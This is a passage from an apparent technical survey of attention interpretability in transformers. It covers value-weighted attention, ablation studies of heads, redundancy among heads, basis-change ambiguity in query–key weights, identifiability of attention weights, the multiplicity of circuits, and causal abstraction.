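The lengths also carried information that the weights lacked. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its length, whereas frequency and attention weight were almost unrelated. BERT thus reduces the contribution of uninformative words through the OV circuit. Kobayashi and colleagues also used the weighted lengths in a German–English translation model to match words with their translations, and did so more accurately than earlier studies had with raw attention.

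The opposite error is also possible. In the head worked by hand, a token with an eighth of the attention could supply most of the output. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports tokens that receive little attention but have very long value vectors. Length alone doesn't determine a token's effect either, because two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out, and later layers may not use the direction a vector points in.

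The correction also changes how to read the scores of Hayes and colleagues, who compared raw weights. A head might put 90% of every row on the first token, whose transformed value is close to zero, and the remaining 10% on whatever word it has found. A program that always attends to the first token would then score 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82, above the mean for any of their models, while missing nearly everything the head writes.

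## Testing whether attention weights matter to the output

Even when weighted by the value vectors, an attention map doesn't show whether a token matters to the model's output. To find out, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. The best-known early tests date from 2019 and used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

### The 2019 experiments

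A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and updates a hidden state at each word. The BiLSTM, a common version, processes the text in both directions, so the vector h_t it produces for each word can reflect every other word in the text. In the models under test, a single attention layer gave each word a weight α_t, and the final classifier received only the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map over the text and took the words with the highest weights to be the reason for the prediction.

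Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights can be used to explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving them to different words should change the prediction. They tested both conditions on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the prediction responds to a small change in each word while the attention weights stay fixed. They ranked the words by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the average rose to between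 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients aren't a definitive measure of importance either, but on nearly every dataset gradients agreed better than attention did with the effect of deleting a word.

The second check in "Attention is not Explanation" shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. The distance between two sets of weights was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose distance from the originals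 was close to the maximum. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model had found the disease, moving the weights did change its answer, probably because a few telltale words decide such cases.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked a less demanding question: whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, leaving aside how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, so that weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Zeroing the highest weight usually changed the output more than zeroing a random one, so the weights carried some information. Yet in roughly 84% to 90% of the test texts, neither change altered the decision of their main model, even though that model typically attended over ten or fewer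 sentences.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in descending order of either weight or gradient until the decision changed. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did. In models without such an encoder, the weight order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

Some simple algebra shows why the encoder matters so much. Suppose it has spread the same information to every position, so that h_t = h for all t. Because the weights sum to 1,

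Σ α_t h_t = h Σ α_t = h

and the classifier receives the same vector whatever the weights are. Real encoders do not go this far, but the more alike they make the vectors, the less the weights can matter. A heat map also prints each weight over a word, when the weight really applies to a vector that may contain information from the whole text.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them and had found new weights for each text separately. Nobody had shown that one trained model could produce all these weights. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation. A classifier that reduces a film review of 179 tokens to a single number will get the same number from many different weightings.

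"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all, by fixing the weights to be equal and comparing F1 scores. F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1. On news topics, the score went from 0.964 to 0.960, so this dataset can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next, eight copies of each model were trained from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the copies already had quite different weights, which makes it less surprising that a deliberate search could find different ones.

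Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. The training minimised

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ∥ α_b)

where the first term is the distance between the new model's predictions and the original's, the second measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets the trade-off. On film reviews, one such model reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and an F1 score of 0.905. The original had scored 0.902. The central finding of Jain and Wallace therefore survives the objection about detached weights, although their search for each text separately had exaggerated how freely the weights can move.

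Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the weights on a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows its F1 scores on four datasets.

| Weights supplied to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
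| Weights from the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three datasets and nearly the best on the fourth, so they are not arbitrary and do pick out words that are informative about the task. This does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. The imitating model classified film reviews as well as the original did, even though its attention weights were of little use to another network.

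Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a system learns to write explanations by imitating human ones, so its explanations may be convincing but may not describe how the model reached its decision. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it.

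*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. It also adopts the view that faithfulness comes in degrees, and adds that any check of an explanation must be able to refute the explanation. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a hostile review is plausible at a glance. It is also correct as a behaviourist reading, which is a record of where the weight went. Faithfulness becomes an issue when someone claims that the model called the review negative because it attended to "waste".

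### Why the results do not carry over directly

Transformers use multi-head attention and self-attention, in which the tokens of a text attend to each other. Serrano and Smith noted that they had tested neither. The formula for the scores probably doesn't matter, since Jain and Wallace got comparable results with the scaled dot product that transformers use. The tested models differ more from transformers in where they apply attention.

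In the BiLSTM classifiers, all information about the text passed through one attention layer, after the encoder had already combined information across words. A transformer has hundreds of heads in many layers, and the residual stream carries each token's vector past all of them. Changing the weights of one head should therefore usually matter less than changing the attention weights in a BiLSTM, but changing many heads should matter more, because attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For example, replacing attention patterns with unsuitable programs quickly ruined the models of Hayes and colleagues.

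A weight on a position is still not a weight on the word at that position, because earlier heads also mix information between positions.

Transformers can also behave differently while attending in nearly the same way. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a language model sometimes produces a word after an instruction not to. When the pull towards the word was strong, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention if the model went on to produce it and 1.2% if the model avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These figures are averages over all heads, and averaging could have obscured a difference in a few important ones. To find such heads, researchers have to test heads separately and decide which ones to test.

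### Choosing heads by pattern or by effect

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two ways of choosing the heads that might be responsible for in-context learning, which here means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. One method finds induction heads, which many researchers had credited with this ability, by their attention pattern on repeated random tokens. The other finds function vector (FV) heads by their effect on the output.

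To compute a head's FV score, Yin and Steinhardt took its average output ā_t over correct prompts for a task t. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt p̃ no longer showed what the task was, and inserted the average in place of the head's own output a. The score is how much this helps the model towards the right answer y:

f(p̃ | a := ā_t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the two methods mostly identified different heads. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores were still related, because in most models FV heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for FV.

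This overlap affected the ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top induction heads with their averages, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell more than it did for random heads. When they spared any head in the top 2% by FV score, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell about as much as it did for random heads. Ablating FV heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The earlier evidence for induction heads thus seems to have come largely from heads that score high on both measures.

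Yin and Steinhardt selected FV heads by their effect on few-shot tasks and then tested them on few-shot tasks, which gives these heads one advantage in the comparison. But they used 26 tasks for scoring and 19 others for the ablations, so the heads were not chosen for the test tasks. The result also depends on model size, since both kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model.

The result also depends on how in-context learning is measured. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues also noticed that ablating most other heads appeared to improve the score. They suggested that when a model gets worse at ordinary prediction, there are more tokens that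 context can help it predict.

In checkpoints saved while the Pythia models were training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt think these heads probably switched from induction to a more effective mechanism, but they also consider the possibility that the heads carry out both, and that the induction score fell because their attention had become more varied. The score would fall in either case, so it can't be used to tell whether the heads stopped performing induction.

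### When removing the heads helps

An attention pattern can also keep its form while its relation to behaviour changes. In *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence*, Tran studied how models learn terms such as "screen reader" and "alt text", using EB*, a score computed from attention patterns that is meant to measure how strongly heads bind a term's tokens into a unit. Real terms scored 0.74 and nonsense combinations 0.26. Early in training, EB* had a rank correlation of +0.57 with the model's performance on the terms. Later the correlation was −0.20, which is weak, so the main change is that the early link disappeared.

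Removing the binding heads lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in a model with 160 million parameters but raised it by 33.3 points in one with 2.8 billion. Tran concludes that larger models no longer need these heads, which then interfere.

The correlations come from 41 terms and 205 prompts, but the abstract gives no sample size for the ablations. The two changes equal one sixth and two sixths, as they would if the test had six items and one answer changed in the small model and two in the large one. An earlier version, *Attention-Head Binding as a Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* (2026), came with a pilot file of 12 prompts, six for each of two tasks (three terms in two variants). If the ablations used these prompts, the reversal comes from three changed answers.

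The other models do not show a clear effect of size either. Ablation made almost no difference in OLMo-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were already near the ceiling. Among five copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random seeds, the heads supported the behaviour in four and suppressed the right answer in one. If the random seed can change the role of such heads at a fixed size, two models of different sizes cannot establish a trend. The training curves for the 2.8-billion model also need some caution, because *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) excluded Pythia-2.8B after finding checkpoints with duplicate weights.

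However, removing some heads can improve accuracy. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads by their attention patterns on four tasks in three models of about a billion active parameters, then ablated them. For each selection that had an effect, Xu also ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers. One task gives two people's cities and asks for one of them again, as in "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". In Pythia 1B, ablating the five heads that best fitted the expected pattern of attention to the right city raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%.

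Four of these five heads were mainly attention sinks and attended only secondarily to the cities. Xu suggests that their output from attending to the first token competed with the real computation. Something similar could explain Tran's result in the larger model, but nobody has tested this. Excluding sinks from the selection wouldn't always help. In OLMo 1B, all five heads selected in the same way were sinks by the same criterion, yet three of them supported the task.

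Another of Xu's tasks shows that the same attention pattern can matter more in one model than in another. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Name-mover heads are those that attend from the last word to the right name. Ablating the top five lowered accuracy by 18 points in OLMoE 1B-7B, compared with 0.5 points for random heads. In Pythia 1B, ablating the top five raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating random heads raised it by 2.7, with a standard deviation of 4. Both models strongly prefer the right name on nearly every prompt. Pythia's name-mover heads attend to that name, but on this test the model does not need them to produce it.

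### Why a null result is ambiguous

Pythia's name-mover heads may contribute to the task even if removing one of them doesn't change accuracy, because other heads may have the same effect. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a wrong answer has a logit of 2. With both heads in place, the right answer leads by 6 − 2 = 4. If we remove either head, it still leads by 1, so accuracy doesn't change. If we remove both, it trails by 2 and the model gets the answer wrong. Testing one head at a time would therefore give two null results, even though the model needs at least one of the heads to answer correctly.

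The results for Pythia 1B follow this pattern in part. Besides the name-mover heads, Xu selected heads that attend to the repeated name ("John" in the example) and are thought to suppress it. Ablating those alone caused a 33-point drop. If the effects were additive, ablating both groups would have caused a drop of 33 − 7 = 26 points. The actual drop was 53 points, and the right name's average lead over the wrong one fell from +4.00 to −0.47. So the name-mover heads do contribute, but their contribution shows only when the other group is also ablated.

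In the worked example, the remaining head does exactly what it did before, but in a trained model, removing one head's output from the residual stream can change what later heads and MLPs compute, and they may compensate for the loss. Kadem and Zheng point out that faithfulness tests that remove components often assume the components are independent, an assumption that both redundancy and compensation break. Olsson and colleagues reduced the problem in small attention-only models by freezing the attention patterns during ablation, so that later heads could not redirect their attention. In models with MLPs, they still found that the effects of ablating heads were not additive. They suggested that an MLP might use two heads and work reasonably well with either one alone.

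*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, identified 16 attention heads that link a shape in a picture to the letter the model should answer with. They are the smallest set with which the researchers could redirect the model to a different item in the picture, but the model can usually give the same answer without them. Blocking these heads and two related ones from attending to the image at the token that names the shape left the answer unchanged in 84.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% when every head was blocked at that token.

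Testing combinations of heads would resolve some of these cases, but a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and far more groups of three. *Causal Head Gating* avoids this search by learning a gate for every head at once, where each gate is a number that scales the head's output. It then classifies heads as facilitating, interfering or irrelevant. In Llama 3 models, it found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for the same task. Whether a head counted as important depended on which other heads were active, so removing a given head may have no single effect.

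A null result can also come from too coarse a measure. Ablating the heads that attend to the repeated name in OLMoE changed accuracy by less than a point, but the correct name's lead fell from 3.95 to 0.95. Large effects need checking against random ablations. In OLMo 1B, ablating five selected heads in the first layer lowered performance on continuing sequences, such as the days of the week, by 81 points, but ablating five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 on average. Much of the drop therefore came from disrupting the first layer, regardless of which heads were ablated.

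### Relevance to the output and content

With suitable controls, an ablation can show that a model's output on certain inputs depends on a head. An attention map cannot show this, so the evidence that heads matter for few-shot tasks is stronger for those Yin and Steinhardt chose by effect than for those they chose by attention pattern. But an ablation removes everything a head writes at once, so it cannot show which part the output depended on. If accuracy on opposites falls, the head may have carried the instruction to give an opposite, a set of likely answers, or just the information that the answer should be one word.

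Inserting a head's output into a different prompt is a more specific test. Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top FV heads for each task and inserted the sum into prompts with shuffled answers. This restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B, so the sum contains something task-specific that the model can use in other prompts. However, the sum is still an average over many prompts and heads, and the result doesn't show how it encodes the task.

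Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied a stricter test to three instruction-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers often assign a role to a head when removing it damages a behaviour, its activation linearly encodes information about the task, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. Quirke also tested whether inserting the activation into another prompt would transfer the computation. It did not do this cleanly in the model and task combinations that received the full test, about eight of the 15. Controls with the same answer or a matching context showed that the inserted activations either did nothing or had broad effects. A head can therefore supply something a computation needs without containing the computation itself.

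## What patterns and circuits leave undetermined

Transplanting a head's output may not show what the head computes. A complete record of its attention pattern may not show this either, because many arrangements of vectors produce the same pattern. In simple cases, researchers can calculate exactly how much a pattern leaves undetermined, and they have since asked the same question about circuits.

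### One pattern from different vectors

The head worked by hand earlier had the query (2,0) and the keys (1,0) and (0,1), which gave scores of 2 and 0 and weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Now take a head with the query (0,1) and the keys (5,2) and (−3,0). Its scores are

(0,1) · (5,2) = 2  and  (0,1) · (−3,0) = 0

so its pattern is identical. The vectors look quite different, however. In the first head, the keys are at right angles and one of them points exactly along the query. In the second, the keys are about 158° apart and neither is within 60° of the query.

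The pattern doesn't even fix the scores. Adding a constant c to every score in a row multiplies every exponential by e^c, which cancels when softmax divides by the total. Scores of 7 and 5 therefore also give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Only the differences between scores in a row can be read off the pattern, here ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. Adding the same vector u to every key has this effect, because

q · (k + u) = q · k + q · u

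and the last term is the same for every key. In a head without rotary position embeddings, a learned bias on the keys therefore does nothing. The query bias behind GPT-2's attention sink is different, since it adds a different amount for each attended token.

Knowing the exact scores would still leave the vectors open. Let M be any invertible matrix, and replace Q by QM and K by KM⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M's transpose. Then

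(QM)(KM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QMM⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

and every score stays the same. The matrix M with rows (0, 1/2) and (−1/3, 5/6) turns the first head above into the second. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that this also works in heads with biases, provided one transforms the biases in the same way. Since one can build M into the weights, the rewritten model gives the same output as the original for every possible text.

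### What survives a change of basis

This change preserves the matrix W_QK, its rank and every query–key product, including its sign. Adding a constant to a row of scores can change their signs, as when adding 3 turns 2 and −1 into 5 and 2. Both changes preserve the differences between scores in the same row.

M can change the lengths of the keys and the angles between them. Suppose it multiplies the first coordinate of every query by 10 and divides the second by 10, while the keys change the opposite way. The keys (1,1) and (1,−1), which were at right angles, become (0.1,10) and (0.1,−10), which point in almost opposite directions. The principal components of the queries, the directions along which they vary most, can change too. If the queries had a spread of 1 along the first axis and 5 along the second, they now have spreads of 10 and 0.5, so the main component moves from the second axis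 to the first.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a quantity which changes under such a rewriting is not a property of the function the model computes. One of their examples is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two models with identical outputs could delete different tokens under this rule. Yao and colleagues propose a measure that avoids the problem:

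d(k₁, k₂)² = average over queries q of (q · k₁ − q · k₂)²

This is the mean squared change in the score when one key replaces the other. For the two heads above, with one query each, it equals 2² = 4. M also does not change the set of residual-stream directions that a head reads, because M acts only inside the head.

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone who generalises from the geometry must show that it is stable across training runs. Gupta and colleagues partly meet this requirement, since they controlled the spread of keys over five random seeds in their experiment. The plot of the model trained on plus signs needs more caution, because a suitable M would move the even numbers' keys away from the plus sign's queries without changing any score. The model therefore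 does not depend on their closeness in the plot.

Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) leave much less freedom. They divide the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair at its own speed as the position changes. For the scores to stay the same at every distance between tokens, M has to commute with all these rotations. If the speeds all differ, M can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. With 64 dimensions per head, this cuts the free parameters in M from 4,096 to 64. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which presents a method for compressing models, considers only rotations and finds that they too must act on each pair separately. But cosines between keys are still arbitrary, as Yao and colleagues show, because M can rescale each pair by a different amount.

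### Ambiguities that new text can resolve

Suppose that in some corpus every name begins with a capital letter and nothing else does. One head gives a score of 3 to names and 0 to other words, and another gives 3 to capitalised words and 0 to the rest. Their attention patterns are the same on every text in the corpus. A third head that gives 2 for being a name and 1 for being capitalised also has the same patterns, as do infinitely many other such mixtures. But the three heads score the lower-case name "anna" differently, at 3, 0 and 2.

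A single new word settles this question, but no text can distinguish a head from the same head rewritten with M, because the two differ only in their choice of coordinates. The first ambiguity comes from not knowing what the head does, and a behaviourist can reduce it by choosing inputs well. The induction score uses random tokens for this purpose, and Li and colleagues used test strings of brackets.

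If all the names in the model's training data were capitalised, training did not require the model to distinguish being a name from being capitalised. Its W_QK may then read a single direction that represents both properties, so neither "name" nor "capitalised" would be quite the right label.

### Recovering weights from a head's output

A pattern can also contain detail that makes no difference to the head's output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional values of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 1/3 each and weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 both give a weighted average of 1, so the rest of the model receives the same number in either case.

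For a text of n tokens, each row of the attention pattern has n weights. If the value vectors have d_v dimensions, a given output imposes at most d_v linear equations on these weights, and the requirement that they sum to 1 adds another. When n is greater than d_v + 1, the weights can vary in at least n − d_v − 1 dimensions without changing the output. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change in any of these dimensions keeps them all positive and gives another valid pattern. BERT's heads have 64-dimensional values, so on a text of 128 tokens each row can vary in at least 63 dimensions. These changes may have to be tiny when nearly all the weight is on one token.

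This result holds the text and the values fixed and lets the weights vary freely, but a real head must compute its weights from queries and keys, using the same matrices for every text. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) argues that the analysis covers only the second half of a head's computation, and finds that the size of the keys matters too. Anyone with the model can print the weights, but the result is still a problem for people who treat each weight as a measure of what a token contributed.

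Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of each row that has no effect on the output. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, both sets of weights reduce to (0, 0.2, 0.4). The token with a value of zero gets zero weight, and the weights no longer sum to 1. On BERT, effective attention equals raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between them falls as texts get longer. Effective attention does not show raw attention's peak on the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with the value-weighted maps of Kobayashi and colleagues. Effective weights can be negative, but *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

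### Different patterns for the same task

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, compared separate models that solve the same task. The models predict the next bracket in nested strings with several bracket types. If a closing bracket comes right after "([", for example, it must be "]". The textbook method is to keep a stack of open brackets and look at the top one. A head that did this would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that seemed to do so.

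The theory covers transformers with two layers, where the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and nesting depth. Wen and colleagues proved that the second layer can predict optimally on strings of every length only if it meets a balance condition. Since a matched pair such as "()" has no bearing on what may come later, its two brackets must cancel out in the head's output. If they left any remainder, one could insert the pair again and again until the remainder swamped everything else, and the model would lose track of which bracket was still open. For the attention scores, this means that

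score of opening bracket − score of its partner

must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. The proof assumes that every bracket contributes something to the output and that layer normalisation rescales it fully.

Very different attention patterns meet this condition, including uniform attention if matching brackets have opposite values. The round brackets in "[()" then cancel, leaving only "[", so the model can identify "]" as the only closing bracket that can come next. The construction that shows balance is sufficient uses a six-layer MLP after the attention for the remaining computation. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern would find no trace of the nesting.

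Wen and colleagues then trained models with two layers and one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most had no stack-like attention pattern. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on one test string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Fixing the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth cut the difference to 0.24. How much the patterns vary therefore depends heavily on how constrained the rest of the model is.

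The models also did not all learn the same rule. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, their accuracy was far from perfect. It was higher in models that came closer to balance, and training the models to be more balanced improved it. Some of the different patterns therefore come from models that agree only on short strings.

A further theorem shows that two transformers pruned from a much larger random network can share any one chosen weight matrix and still compute different functions. The proof establishes that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. Wen and colleagues criticise methods that examine one component alone, and say that this criticism does not contradict work on whole circuits.

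### Many circuits for one behaviour

A circuit in this wider sense is a set of components and connections that reproduces some behaviour of the model. It is a mechanistic account, and one might expect it to be less ambiguous than an attention pattern. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this, such as

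(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the right answer for all four inputs, but they compute different things on the way.

Méloux and colleagues ran every part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then listed the ways of labelling each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when those neurons were intervened on. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

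As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because it left the network less spare capacity.

These networks have no attention. XOR also has only four distinct inputs apart from noise, so the behaviour only weakly constrains an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

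Preferring the smallest circuit does not solve the problem. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network copies its input X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either node alone reproduces the behaviour, so there are two smallest circuits. The circuit with only A predicts that setting A to 0 makes the output 0, but in the full network the output still follows X through B. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the effect of every intervention on a single node. The two heads that each add 3 to a logit are redundant in the same way.

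### Whether the differences matter

Two circuits with different parts may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, but the tokens came from different frequency bands in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each circuit generally worked on the other bands too. A core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

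To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In these models, the tests did find two mechanisms. The researchers conclude that the search algorithm picks one circuit from a class of interchangeable ones. Their circuits consist of connections between whole heads and MLPs, so they could have missed differences between single features.

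Other evidence is less reassuring. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst must make when searching for a circuit, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons vary between inputs for the same task.

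Having several explanations is sometimes harmless because they differ only in how much detail they include. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that changing the level changes the interpretation. Differences in level do not account for the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues kept the level fixed and most of the explanations they counted still conflict.

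### Causal abstraction

The search that starts from an algorithm belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network's internal state so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

In the earlier prompt, Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a drink to someone. A candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second, and it answers with the other name, here "Mary". To test this, researchers run the model on another prompt in which the first name is repeated, copy the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold the variable, and insert it into the run on the original prompt. The algorithm now predicts "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the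 model's answer matches the algorithm's.

The variable may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates, and then swap some of those coordinates. They usually choose a rotation, which assumes that the model stores the variable along straight directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map.

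Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, different inputs always lead to different hidden states, every layer has some state that produces each output, and the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps. Because each hidden state then identifies its input, the map rather than the network can do the computation, like a huge lookup table. It can find the input, work out what the algorithm would do, and send the altered state to one that gives the desired answer.

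Such maps are also learnable in practice. In Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, a flexible nonlinear map reached perfect accuracy on the task with names even when the models had random weights. The theorem does not cover these randomly weighted models, because they can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

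### Restricting the map and testing new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not justify it formally. There is also growing evidence that models store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test prompts used names that were not in its training prompts, as one would expect of a lookup table. However, a map can pass such a test without matching the model's own computation.

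*Parasite Features*, a later study by Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), shows that linear maps can mislead as well, because a map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, g for the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman") and n for grammatical number, and the model chooses a plural verb when n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1. We can also describe the state by g and w = n − g, an invertible linear change of coordinates. For "man", w = −1 − (−1) = 0. If we replace g with +1 from a sentence about a woman and keep w at 0, then n = w + g = 1, and the model produces a plural verb. Gender appears to control the verb only because the choice of coordinates connects them.

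The researchers found such a map from gender to plural verbs in Pythia-1B. That mechanism is implausible for a competent model of English, but their other case is more plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and an established benchmark suggests that it might use a variable for carrying the one. Rotations alone had failed to locate this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates appeared to succeed, and swapping the variable changed the tens digit as predicted.

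Two checks gave evidence against this interpretation. When the researchers removed those two dimensions from the hidden state, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This result is not conclusive, because other parts of the model could have compensated. In the second check, the researchers moved hidden states around the two-dimensional plane and recorded the model's answers. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. When they tested a genuine feature, the grammatical number of a subject, the two directions agreed, and singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

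Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring a single explanation, and asking only that an explanation help predict or control the model. By that standard, the map for carrying has some value because it lets a researcher change the tens digit, but it is still a poor account of how Llama adds.

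## Explaining attention scores by the features of queries and keys

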